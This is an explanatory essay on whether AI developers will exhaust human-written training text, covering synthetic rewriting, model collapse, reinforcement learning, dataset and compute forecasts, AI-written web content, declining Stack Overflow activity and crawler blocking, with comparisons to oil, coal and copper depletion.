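The most common substitute for new human text is existing human text reworded by a model. For example, a developer has a model rewrite a web page as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers, then trains a new model on the result. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, October 2026) measures how much rewriting helps and whether a model can surpass the one that did the rewriting.

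They extended the standard loss formula with two terms. One depends on R, the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and the other is a penalty for repeating the original text. They also counted the cost of the rewriting:

C = 6ND + 4N_r × R × D

C is the total computation, N and D are the new model's numbers of parameters and training tokens, and N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter. If the rewriter is as large as the new model, a rewritten token takes two thirds more computation in total than a human-written one. A much smaller rewriter adds little computation. Rewritten text looks like a backstop, a substitute available in any quantity for a known amount of computation, provided that it serves the same purpose as human text.

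In the first experiment, human text was plentiful. The researchers used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with rewrites by SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They trained small models with eleven different shares of rewritten text and fitted the formula to the results. It predicted that a share of 32% would be best for a 22-billion-parameter model trained with 33 times as much computation as the largest run in the fit. They then trained large models with shares of 0%, 32%, 50% and 100%, and 32% gave the lowest loss.

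Average loss across 16 kinds of text was 1.061 bits per byte with human text alone and 0.983 with 32% rewrites. The rewriter's loss was 0.972, but it had taken ten times as much computation to train, and the model trained with rewrites beat it on 10 of the 16 kinds of text. So a rewriter's performance does not limit that of the models that learn from it. Qin and colleagues had projected from models of up to 600 million parameters that rewording would stop helping above 7 billion. The 22-billion-parameter result counts strongly against that projection.

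The gain was very uneven, however. A third of the average improvement came from computer code, where the loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694. The loss fell by about 1% on Wikipedia articles and rose slightly on two collections of ordinary web pages. FineWeb-Edu contains little code, whereas SmolLM2 had been trained on large specialised collections of code and mathematics. Much of the benefit therefore came from other human text that reached the new model through the rewriter. The best share of rewrites rose to 100% for code and mathematics, but this reflects the gaps in FineWeb-Edu more than any ability of models to do without human writing.

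The second experiment more closely resembles the situation of a developer that has run out of text. The researchers limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of human text. For each of four model sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained a rewriter of the same size on that text. To teach each rewriter to follow instructions, they also gave it 1,000 sample rewrites from a stronger model. These samples could add little outside knowledge.

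Adding rewrites still helped all four model sizes, each of which ended with a lower loss than its best run on human text alone. Without rewrites, the 3-billion-parameter model began to get worse after the equivalent of three passes through the text. The best share of rewrites for the largest model rose from 13% with three passes' worth of computation to 71% with 24. On questions about facts and common sense, though, human text alone gave better results until the computation exceeded six passes' worth.

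These rewrites cannot contain many facts missing from the original 5 billion tokens. They probably help because a model that sees the same fact in several forms is less likely to memorise one wording. Rewording is therefore more like steam injection, which gets more out of an old oil field, than like kerosene. It fails the second condition for a substitute, but it can still stretch the stock of text. Nobody knows by how much at the scale that matters, because 5 billion tokens is about 1/20,000 of the distinct, usable text on the indexed web. When Roberts and colleagues started from a different collection of filtered web text, rewriting helped less.

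Text that a model composes more freely also has limits as training data. Roberts and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a model with 123 billion parameters wrote new mathematical text based on web pages about mathematics. The benefit of training other models on this text levelled off at about 300 billion tokens.

### What became of model collapse

For a time many people expected model-written text to ruin the models trained on it. The main evidence came from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024). Shumailov and colleagues trained a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Each model left out some of the rarer things in its training text, so they were missing from the next model's training data. By the ninth round, the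 model responded to a prompt about medieval churches with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The result was correct, but it depended on discarding the human text in every round. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original text, the models got only slightly worse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) studied what happens if each round's output is added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow with every round. If the data accumulate, the second round adds only 1/4 as much error as the first, the third adds 1/9, and so on. This is the same series as in the example of the resource that lasts for ever, so the total added error approaches 1.64 times what the first round added.

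Developers accumulate and filter data, so the kind of collapse reported in 2024 does not limit them. Later research has focused on how best to mix human and synthetic text. Kang and colleagues (2025, summarised by Roberts and colleagues) trained more than a thousand models on combinations of web and synthetic text. The best combinations with reworded text contained about 30% of it, and reworded text alone gave worse results than human text. There is still some reason to be careful about where text comes from, and Roberts and colleagues used only web pages collected before 2023 so that their "human" text would contain little written by models.

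### Practice with answers that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning is a better substitute than rewording, but it works for fewer purposes. The developer rewards the model for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, such as answering a math question with a known answer or writing a program that passes a set of tests. The model can therefore learn from solutions that no person wrote.

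In board games, self-play can replace human games entirely. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a language model could get better at reasoning problems without being shown worked solutions. Training this way raised its R1-Zero model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition from 15.6% to over 70%.

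This meets the first condition for mathematics and code, where a developer needs answers to be correct but not to resemble human writing. It only partly meets the second, because R1-Zero began as a model already trained on about 15 trillion tokens, most of them human text, and people wrote most of the problems used to train it further. But a developer can do more training with the same starting model and problems by using more computation, so, unlike in pre-training, the need for text does not grow in proportion to the amount of training.

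*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), from the institute Forethought, argues that AI progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good internet text, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. This is a judgement, since nobody can observe a world with more text. If it is right, it is evidence against the claim that progress stops when text runs short, but not against the claim that text is running short.

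Forethought expects a different difficulty once AI systems are better than human experts, because developers will then have no better human work to draw on and will have to create better examples from scratch. Until now, developers have improved their data mostly by bringing it closer to the best human work. They filter out poor pages, hire experts to demonstrate their work, and build practice tasks from existing software. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples.

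Forethought does not think this is impossible. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so people can already set tasks that produce results better than their own. A model can also think about a problem for a long time and then teach a faster model. Data in many fields has been approaching the human level for some time, apparently without a slowdown, so Forethought thinks the effect may be small.

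The wider argument concerns an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster. Forethought claims that the lack of superhuman data would slow each step but not stop the acceleration. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still speeds up. The conclusion depends on the slowdown factor staying the same. If it doubled at each step, so that the improvements took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, each would take 18 months and there would be no acceleration. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant factor but no data, which would be hard to get in advance.

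The benefits of reinforcement learning also still carry over to other kinds of work only to a limited extent, Forethought notes. A model that has practised programming does not automatically become good at choosing which experiment to run, so a developer may need to build separate practice tasks for each part of a job. Whale products similarly needed separate replacements for lighting, lubrication and corsets, and the cheapest replacement arrived decades before the others.

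### Facts and unrecorded know-how

A model cannot work out the population of a particular village or how a particular factory fixes a jammed machine, however much it practises mathematics. It has to get such facts from a record, and rewriting the record does not add more of them.

A model does not always need to be trained on a fact that someone has already written down, because it can search for the page when a user asks. Search reduces how much the model has to memorise, but someone must still write the page, and looking up a fact is a poor replacement for understanding a subject.

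Images, video and audio contain a great deal that nobody has written down. Recorded speech is the closest match to written text, because a transcript of a lecture or an interview is ordinary human language. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, trained models with up to 30 billion parameters on combinations of text, speech, images and other data. The different kinds of data competed for capacity in small models, but some combinations began to help once the models were large enough. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on both speech and text did better than equivalent models trained on either one. Other media therefore do add something, but the size of a video archive in tokens does not show how much text it could replace, because a film of an operation teaches different things from a surgical textbook.

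That difference is an advantage where no textbook exists. Forethought calls this a lack of coverage, rather than of quantity or quality, and proposes recording people at work to fill the gap. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, developers would have over 300 years of experience to train models on. Whether that is enough depends on how efficiently models learn. Forethought expects them to learn as efficiently as people by then, but only because it assumes that AI systems will already have greatly improved training methods. Today's models need much more data than a human apprentice.

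Some employers will refuse to share their methods. Forethought suggests that an AI company could pay these employers more than the methods are worth to them, or train a separate model for each employer's exclusive use. A separate model would satisfy the employer but would not add to the data available for everyone else's models.

New discoveries create similar gaps. Current models learned the main machine learning techniques from millions of human-written articles, tutorials and programs. If an AI system invented a new technique, there would be only one description of it. Forethought thinks models would be worse at using such techniques than those covered in their original training data, until developers generated many examples or found training methods that needed fewer. Synthetic text could fill this gap, because the system could test the technique and record the results.

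Unrecorded know-how is thus more like nitrogen than phosphorus. It is abundant, but models cannot use it until someone does the expensive work of converting it. If a craft died with its last practitioner, however, there is no other source for it.

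## Demand and the date of exhaustion

Reworded text and practice problems delay exhaustion by reducing how much new human writing a developer needs. The date of exhaustion depends on this demand as much as on the size of the stock, and forecasters have made large mistakes about both.

### How much time a larger stock buys

Suppose the largest training run uses D₀ tokens this year, and that this number grows by a factor of g every year. After t years a run uses D₀ × g^t tokens. It reaches a stock of S tokens when D₀ × g^t = S, so

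t = ln(S/D₀) / ln g

If the stock turns out to be m times larger, S becomes mS and the date moves back by

delay = ln m / ln g

A larger stock delays exhaustion by an amount that depends only on how many times larger it is and how fast use grows. Doubling the stock delays exhaustion by one doubling time of demand, and a tenfold increase delays it by 3.3 doubling times.

Oil and copper need a small adjustment, because each year's use comes out of what is left. If use has always grown at the same rate, total use to date grows at that rate too, and the rule still holds. If a forecaster counts use only from today, the rule gives an upper limit on the delay. In the table from *The Limits to Growth*, for example, five times as much copper would last 27 years longer, while the rule gives 36 years.

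| Resource and growth in use | Delay from twice the stock (years) | Delay from ten times the stock (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Copper at 2.5% a year, the rate since 1970 | 28 | 93 |
| British coal at 3.5% a year, the rate Jevons extrapolated | 20 | 67 |
| Oil at 7% a year | 10 | 34 |
| Training text at 140% a year | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The oil row uses slightly slower growth than the 7.9% a year that Hubbert recorded for the United States before 1930. The text row uses the central estimate from Villalobos and colleagues, that datasets grow 2.4-fold a year. Across their range of growth rates, a tenfold increase in the stock of text delays exhaustion by 2.1 to 3.7 years. The same proportional increase in reserves delays exhaustion about thirteen times as long for oil as for text, provided datasets keep growing at this pace.

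A change in the growth rate of datasets can move the date of exhaustion far more than a change in the stock of text. The largest datasets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates the effective stock at about 300 trillion. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, they will reach the size of the stock after 3.9 years. If they grew by 55% a year instead, it would take twice as long. Without slower growth, the stock would have to be thirty times as large to provide the same four extra years.

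The stock also grows, by up to 10% a year in Epoch AI's forecast. Subtracting the logarithm of the stock's growth factor from ln g in both formulas accounts for this. At today's rates, the correction adds only a few months to the time until exhaustion. But if datasets ever grew no faster than the stock, training runs would never exhaust it.

A mistaken growth rate changed the 1972 table's exhaustion date for copper by 20 years. Assuming five times the known reserves, the table gave a date of 2018. With the growth that actually followed, the date would have been 2038.

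### Pennsylvania anthracite

Production can also peak because demand falls. Pennsylvania miners produced 99.6 million short tons of anthracite, a hard coal, in 1917 but only 4 million in 1983. Deming notes that the whole production history closely follows a symmetric Hubbert curve. Yet in the 1980s geologists still counted about 7 billion tons that miners might extract, enough for 70 years at the 1917 rate or 1,750 years at the 1983 rate.

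Someone who fitted Hubbert's straight line to the production figures around 1950 would have got a plausible total and might have concluded that the coal was nearly gone. The total would have been a good forecast of how much anthracite people went on to mine, but no indication of how much was in the ground.

Deming takes the example from Peter McCabe, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, who attributed the decline in anthracite production to falling demand. Customers could buy cheaper fuels, and deliveries of anthracite were unreliable. Depletion played some part, since miners had already worked the most accessible beds. The geology of the rest made it hard to use machines, which kept anthracite expensive and gave customers another reason to switch fuels. But they would probably have paid the higher price if there had been no competing fuel.

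McCabe (1998), in *Energy Resources*, argued that demand shapes the production history of a fossil fuel more than geology does. In what he called a closed market, there is only one source of energy. Its price may fall at first as producers expand, but it rises in the long run as the fuel gets harder to extract. In an open market, several sources compete, and prices stay level or fall. McCabe thought the world was then close to an open market and saw little reason to expect much higher prices for a few decades. He also accepted that fossil fuels are finite and that their prices would eventually rise unless other sources replaced them.

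Training data has substitutes in some areas but not in others. In mathematics and code, practice problems with checkable answers compete with human text, so the market is fairly open. It is closed for facts that exist only in a written record.

The anthracite case also affects how to read future evidence about text. If the largest datasets stop growing around 2028, developers may have run out of text, or they may have found that more text was no longer worth the computation. The halt would be better evidence of scarcity if developers were also repeating the same text more often and paying more for new material. If good public text was going unused, the cause would be demand.

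### Oil demand after the Hormuz crisis

Oil demand may be approaching a peak. The International Energy Agency (IEA) published its *World Energy Outlook 2026* in November, almost nine months into a war that has disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. The IEA projects that world oil demand will peak by 2030, according to *As attention spans move on from Iran, the world is forever changed* (Blum, 2026).

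That projection depends on what governments do, and the IEA sets out several possibilities instead of a single forecast. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that its main scenarios changed little from the previous year's, when fossil fuel use was due to peak before 2030 unless governments abandoned their stated policies. The scenarios therefore look roughly like this:

- **Current policies.** Governments carry out only the policies already in force and drop the rest of their plans. Fossil fuel use does not peak before 2030.
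- **Stated policies.** Governments also carry out policies that they have firmly developed but not yet brought into force. The oil peak by 2030 most likely belongs to this scenario.
- **Net zero by 2050.** The IEA starts from the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C by 2100 and works out what would have to happen. This is a route to a target, so it is no guide to what oil demand will probably be.
- **A stronger response to Hormuz.** In this new case, countries do more to protect themselves from another shock. Oil demand could be about 4% lower by 2035 as a result, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*.

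*IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels* (Beer, 2026) describes only incremental reductions in fossil fuel demand in four of the IEA's five possible futures.

Even short-range forecasts have changed quickly. In June the IEA cut its forecast for 2026 oil demand by 0.7 million barrels a day and expected a fall of 1.1 million, according to World Oil's *IEA cuts 2026 oil demand outlook as Hormuz reopening nears* (2026). This implies that it had previously expected a fall of about 0.4 million. Gulf News' *Global oil demand expected to decline by 1.6 mb/d in 2026* reports that by August the IEA expected a fall of 1.6 million, about four times its forecast before June, followed by a rise of 2.4 million in 2027.

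People used less oil in 2026 because the war cut supplies and made fuel expensive. The IEA expected them to buy more again once exports recovered, so the drop is not a demand peak like anthracite's. A peak by 2030 under stated policies would be a demand peak, because oil would be available and buyers would want less of it. It would match the date in UKERC's 2009 forecast but would not support the forecast's reasoning, which rested on declining oil fields.

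### Jevons on efficiency

Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would increase demand for it and so bring exhaustion closer. He called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to suppose that using fuel economically meant using less of it. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they needed for a ton of iron by more than two-thirds, yet their total coal consumption rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863, as cheaper iron attracted many more buyers.

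The effect depends on how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. Suppose furnaces become e times as efficient, the price of iron falls in proportion, and a 1% lower price raises sales of iron by ε%. Coal use then changes by a factor of

e^(ε − 1)

If efficiency triples and ε is 0.5, coal use falls by 42%. If ε is 1.5, it rises by 73%. Jevons's conclusion therefore holds only when ε is above 1. The Scottish figures also overstate the effect. Iron output must have risen more than thirtyfold, but railways and new machinery would have raised demand for iron even without better furnaces.

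Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of AI performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year, with a range of 1.3 to 6.3. A developer satisfied with last year's performance could cut computation by a factor of 2.5 and, under the compute-optimal rule, text by a factor of 1.6. But developers compete to have the best model, so they have good reason to use the savings to train a stronger one, as Jevons would have expected.

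Every extra ton of iron used up some coal, but a chatbot can serve another million people without any more training text. Cheap, popular AI can bring the exhaustion date closer only indirectly, by bringing in money for larger training runs and by making overtraining more worthwhile, both of which raise the demand for text.

### How much text training runs use

Epoch AI's forecast of demand averages two projections. One extends the past growth of datasets, which would put the largest above 1,000 trillion tokens by the end of the decade. The other estimates how much computation developers can afford in future and applies the compute-optimal rule, under which a training run of C operations needs about √(20C/6) tokens. The two agree until around 2030. After that the second grows more slowly, because the supply of chips, electricity and money limits how fast computation can grow. Even so, it allows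 for spending of up to 1% of the world's economic output.

Together they imply that a training run will reach the limit in 2028 with about 5 × 10^28 operations, for which the rule gives roughly 400 trillion tokens. At the end of 2026, the leading developers were probably well behind this pace. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. The rule gives 18 trillion tokens for 10^26 operations. If datasets had kept growing 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, the largest would have had about 58 trillion by the end of 2026, and a compute-optimal run on that many tokens would take about 10^27 operations.

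Many of the Claude models used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations, according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. That total also includes reinforcement learning, which needs little new human text. If half of 10^26 operations went into reinforcement learning, the compute-optimal amount of text for the other half would be only 13 trillion tokens.

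凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the computation behind Claude and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. Anthropic's models improved with less growth in computation than outsiders had assumed, so the company did not put all the computation it saved through efficiency into larger runs.

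None of this refutes Epoch AI's forecast, which concerns the largest training run in the world, because a claim about "most" models allows for a few much larger ones. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user who replied to backslashN, thinks that Anthropic's biggest models may have used more, and guesses that a run planned for January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other companies may be using more computation for similar results.

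### Why computation is a poor guide to text

A limit on computation does not put a tight limit on text, because developers can overtrain. If a developer uses k tokens per parameter, a run of C operations reads

D = √(kC/6)

tokens. The table applies this to a run of 10^26 operations.

| Tokens per parameter | Where the ratio comes from | Tokens read (trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The 2022 compute-optimal rule | 18 |
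| 60 | Nesov's guess for some Claude Opus models | 32 |
| 100 | Overtraining by a factor of 5 | 41 |
| 2,000 | Overtraining by a factor of 100, as with the smallest Llama 3 | 183 |

Nesov's ratio is higher than 20 partly because he assumes the models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. He counts only those active parameters, and thinks the most efficient ratio for such a model is well above the 2022 figure. He also suspects that developers keep training models past their most efficient point and release the later versions. He is an outsider inferring this from prices and published loss curves, and he previously guessed a ratio of 120.

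The last row is unlikely for the most powerful models. Villalobos and colleagues point out that developers overtrain their largest models less because overtraining them costs so much. They consider overtraining by a factor of 5 reasonable. The data would then run out about a year earlier, with a training run of 6 × 10^27 operations, still 60 times Kaplan's figure.

Published dataset sizes confirm that training text and computation do not always grow together. In 2024 the largest disclosed datasets included those for Databricks' DBRX (12 trillion tokens) and Meta's Llama 3 (15 trillion). In 2025 Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, and Meta reported about 40 trillion, including images and video, for Llama 4 Scout. The largest disclosed figure thus more than doubled in a year, in line with Epoch AI's trend. But Moonshot AI used 15.5 trillion tokens that year for Kimi K2, a much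 larger model than Scout.

Scout has only 17 billion active parameters, so its training took about 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of Kaplan's figure of 10^26. Yet its dataset was more than twice the 18 trillion tokens that the compute-optimal rule gives for Kaplan's figure. A Claude model could likewise have used much more text than the rule suggests.

These totals also don't show how much distinct human text a developer used, since they can include synthetic data, repeated passages and other media. Qwen3's dataset, for example, included text that earlier Qwen models had generated. The companies with the most powerful models mostly publish no figures. Epoch AI left GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of its trend for that reason, and could only infer from their estimated computation that each might have used about 13 trillion tokens. Developers usually keep their computation secret too, for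 competitive reasons, so Kaplan's disclosure was unusual.

Even so, the table below shows roughly how the new information changes the date. It takes 400 trillion tokens as the limit and assumes that computation grows fourfold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's 2024 revision.

| Computation in the largest run | Limit reached with 20 tokens per parameter | With 60 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 in mid-2026 | Around the start of 2031 | Early 2030 |
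| 1.5 × 10^27 in January 2027 | Mid-2029 | Late 2028 |

The dates in the top row are too late if any developer trained a larger model in 2026, which is likely. The bottom row depends on Nesov's guess. All four dates fall within Epoch AI's range of 2026 to 2032, and most are later than its central estimate of 2028. They depend more on how fast computation grows than on anything else in the table. If computation only doubled each year, the top-left date would move from 2031 to 2035.

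## Where text differs from a physical resource

Training on text does not use it up the way extraction depletes an oil field, so a developer that reaches the limit in 2028 or 2031 will still have all the text it had the year before. Text also differs from oil in how it is replenished, who can withhold it and how much one more unit is worth, but not all of these differences are reassuring.

### Training leaves the text intact

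Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, give a kilogram of rice and an hour of an accountant's time as examples. Data is non-rival because any number of firms can use the same census or the same million labelled images at once. Jones and Tonetti write that if machinery were non-rival, every car worker could use the whole industry's equipment at the same time.

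Competing AI developers can train on the same text without using it up. Ten oil companies sharing a field of 100 million barrels get 10 million each on average, whereas ten AI developers can each train on all of the roughly 100 trillion distinct, usable tokens on the indexed web.

If an oil field refills every night but never holds more than 100 barrels, a town that burns 60 barrels a day will never run short. If the town's needs grow 2.4-fold a year, as training datasets have, it will reach the limit in about seven months. It will still have 100 barrels a day indefinitely, but it can no longer expand by burning more oil. A developer past the exhaustion date can similarly keep training on the available text but can't expand by using more of it.

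The imaginary oil field differs from text in two ways. Ten towns would have to divide the field's 100 barrels, whereas every developer can use all of the text. Text also keeps its full value only for a new model, because extra passes by the same model are worth less. Non-rivalry therefore removes the concern that the supply of text will decline, but it does not make the supply grow.

Hoarding text is also more wasteful than hoarding oil. Oil left in the ground can be used later, so an owner may have good reason to wait. Keeping text from a second developer saves nothing, because the first developer's use doesn't deplete it. If ten companies each hold 10 trillion tokens of private text, sharing would let each train on 100 trillion, whereas pooling their oil would still leave each with only a tenth of the total. Jones and Tonetti nevertheless expect firms to hoard data, for fear that selling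 it will help a competitor replace them.

### New writing and machine writing

Unlike the imaginary field, the stock of text grows a little. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded 180–500 trillion tokens in 2024, equal to 6–16% of everything on the web, including pages that search engines cannot reach. Much of this writing goes to closed platforms. At their highest growth rate of 10% a year, the indexed web would gain about 50 trillion tokens in a year, or 10 trillion usable ones if a fifth is good enough.

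New writing adds up to 10 trillion distinct tokens a year, as much as the largest datasets contained in 2024. But a developer that had used all 100 trillion existing tokens and wanted to keep growing its dataset 2.4-fold a year would need another 140 trillion in the first year. Datasets can therefore keep growing after the exhaustion date, but at up to 10% a year instead of 140%.

Web pages also disappear. Studies cited by Villalobos and colleagues find that between 2% and 16% of links stop working each year, which may be one reason Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade. A developer who has archived a page keeps its text after the website has gone, so archives can grow even if the live web does not.

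Models now write part of what appears online. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran detection software on the pages and corrected for its errors, partly by checking how often it flagged pages that predate ChatGPT. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

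*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, reports much lower figures from the same archive.

| Pages | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| English-language | 33% | 10% |
| .com | 30% | 9% |
| .org | 15% | 5% |
| .edu | 6% | 1% |
| .gov | 6% | 1% |

The domain figures are not quite comparable, because the Pew study covers only English pages. But both teams used the same main detector, so much of the gap probably comes from what they counted and how they handled errors. Bestvater and colleagues report the pages the detector flagged as showing significant signs of AI. Visokay and colleagues also estimate how much AI text the detectors miss. The threefold difference is a good reason not to treat either figure as exact. Both studies still find a rapid rise in AI text, and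 far less of it on university and government sites.

The Pew Research Center study found signs of AI in over a third of English pages published since ChatGPT's release. That figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code. Pew says these pages make up 10% to 15% of each sample and are not a random selection.

These percentages don't show that people are writing less. If companies add machine-written pages to what people would have written anyway, the amount of human writing is unchanged but it is harder to find, much as miners have to process more rock when the grade of ore falls. Developers can look for it on heavily linked websites and in older archives. Nearly four fifths of the increase in AI text came from the least-linked websites, which include small businesses and personal pages. In the most heavily linked group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 12%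 of pages contained AI text. Pages archived before late 2022 contain almost none. Dilution makes exhaustion slightly more worrying, mainly because it makes new text harder to sort.

### Fewer questions in public

A better sign that people are writing less in public comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives the counts from the site's own database:

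| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2019 | 1,755,877 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 |

The number had already fallen by 39% between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and users had long complained of hostile moderation. A smaller sister site for developers of the Ethereum blockchain followed a similar course. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that questions there fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, but that the most experienced users had largely stopped supplying the accepted answers by 2022. Chatbots probably made an existing decline much steeper.

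The missing questions may be ones models can already answer. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) classified 54,600 Stack Overflow questions about Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from a third of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The loss of basic questions was concentrated in subjects the site had already covered thoroughly. Han and colleagues conclude that complex, less common knowledge persists.

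If the Python percentages hold for the whole site, advanced questions rose from 15% to 54% of the total, but their number fell by almost 90%. In 2022 the site received about 111,000 questions a month, of which nearly 17,000 would have been advanced. In December 2025 it received 3,314, of which about 1,800 would have been advanced.

Other forums have held up better. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compares 26 advice communities on Reddit with 90 hobby communities, where a chatbot is less of a substitute. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts to the advice communities rose by an estimated 5% relative to the hobby ones, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. The paper also repeats the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and finds apparent effects as large as those in other studies, which is a good reason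 to distrust estimates of ChatGPT's effect that lack a comparison group. But the main comparison ends in May 2023, so it does not show what happened once far more people used chatbots.

Even Stack Overflow's collapse barely affects the total amount of text. If a question and its answers average 2,000 tokens, which is probably generous, the site's busiest year added about 4 billion tokens, or 0.004% of the distinct, usable text on the indexed web. The loss matters more for keeping models up to date. When a new programming tool appears, its users find faults that the manual leaves out. They used to describe these faults publicly, but many now describe them to a chatbot, and only the company that runs it sees the conversation. Villalobos and colleagues list users' messages as a possible source of training data, so that company may still train on these descriptions, but other developers can no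 longer collect them.

Publishers are also losing some of their reasons to write. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a study of 68,879 Google searches, in which people clicked on an ordinary result 15% of the time when there was no AI summary and 8% of the time when there was one. In mid-2025, Google's search crawler copied about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a website. The ratio was 1,700 to one for OpenAI's crawler and 73,000 to one for Anthropic's, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026).

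Burning oil does not affect how quickly new oil forms. Training does not itself affect how quickly people write new text, but the resulting chatbots may slow it. This possibility makes exhaustion more worrying in the long run, especially for recent and specialised knowledge.

### When owners withdraw access

A website's robots.txt file tells crawlers which pages they may copy. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a Data Provenance Initiative study, traced the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 domains behind three widely used training datasets. In mid-2023, about 1% of the datasets' tokens came from sites that completely barred at least one of the main AI or archive crawlers. By April 2024, the share had risen to 5–7% overall and 20–33% for the domains that supplied the most text. Terms of service restricted 45–55% of the tokens in some way, though most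 crawlers ignored those terms.

Blocking has continued to spread. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that about 11% of the million most popular websites completely blocked OpenAI's training crawler in September 2025, as did 25% of the top thousand. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler in January 2026. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reports that the proportion of its customers' sites reached by OpenAI's crawler fell from 35% to 29% within a year, as more customers blocked the crawler.

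Some site owners may never have deliberately chosen whether to allow AI crawlers. Cloudflare began moving to block them by default in July 2025, and *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites an estimate that publishing software or search-optimisation tools generate at least 10% of robots.txt files. A change in one company's default settings can therefore close or reopen many sites to crawlers at once.

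Blocking a crawler mainly affects text that people have yet to publish, because earlier copies remain. People sometimes compare it with an oil embargo, but importers under an embargo soon use up the oil they have stored. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20% of the tokens one educational dataset gathered before 2024 came from pages whose domains now bar Common Crawl from them. Developers can still download that dataset.

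An embargo can't recover oil that customers have already burned, but a court that upholds a copyright claim could make a developer pay for copies it took years ago, or delete them. Copyright protects wording and not facts, though, so a developer can often get the same facts from another page. Owners can also choose which crawlers to allow. Le Monde and the Washington Post, for example, let OpenAI's in while barring others.

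Losing access to part of the stock does little to the date of exhaustion. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, the formula for the delay from a larger stock also gives the effect of a smaller one:

| Part of the stock lost | How much earlier the text runs out |
|---|---|
| 7%, the top estimate for robots.txt in 2024 | 1 month |
| 24%, all pages containing AI text in August 2026 | 4 months |
| 33%, the top estimate for the largest domains | 5 months |
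| 55%, the top estimate for terms of service | 11 months |

The calculation treats all text as equally useful, but owners do not block at random, so restrictions are a minor worry for the quantity of text and a larger one for its quality. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, 55% of news outlets with a reputation for accuracy blocked OpenAI, compared with 4% of those with a poor reputation. The first group supplied 0.46% of the tokens in a 2020 release of the FineWeb dataset and 0.26% in 2025. Some of that fall may have other causes, since sites only began blocking AI crawlers in large numbers in 2023.

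### The value of one more token

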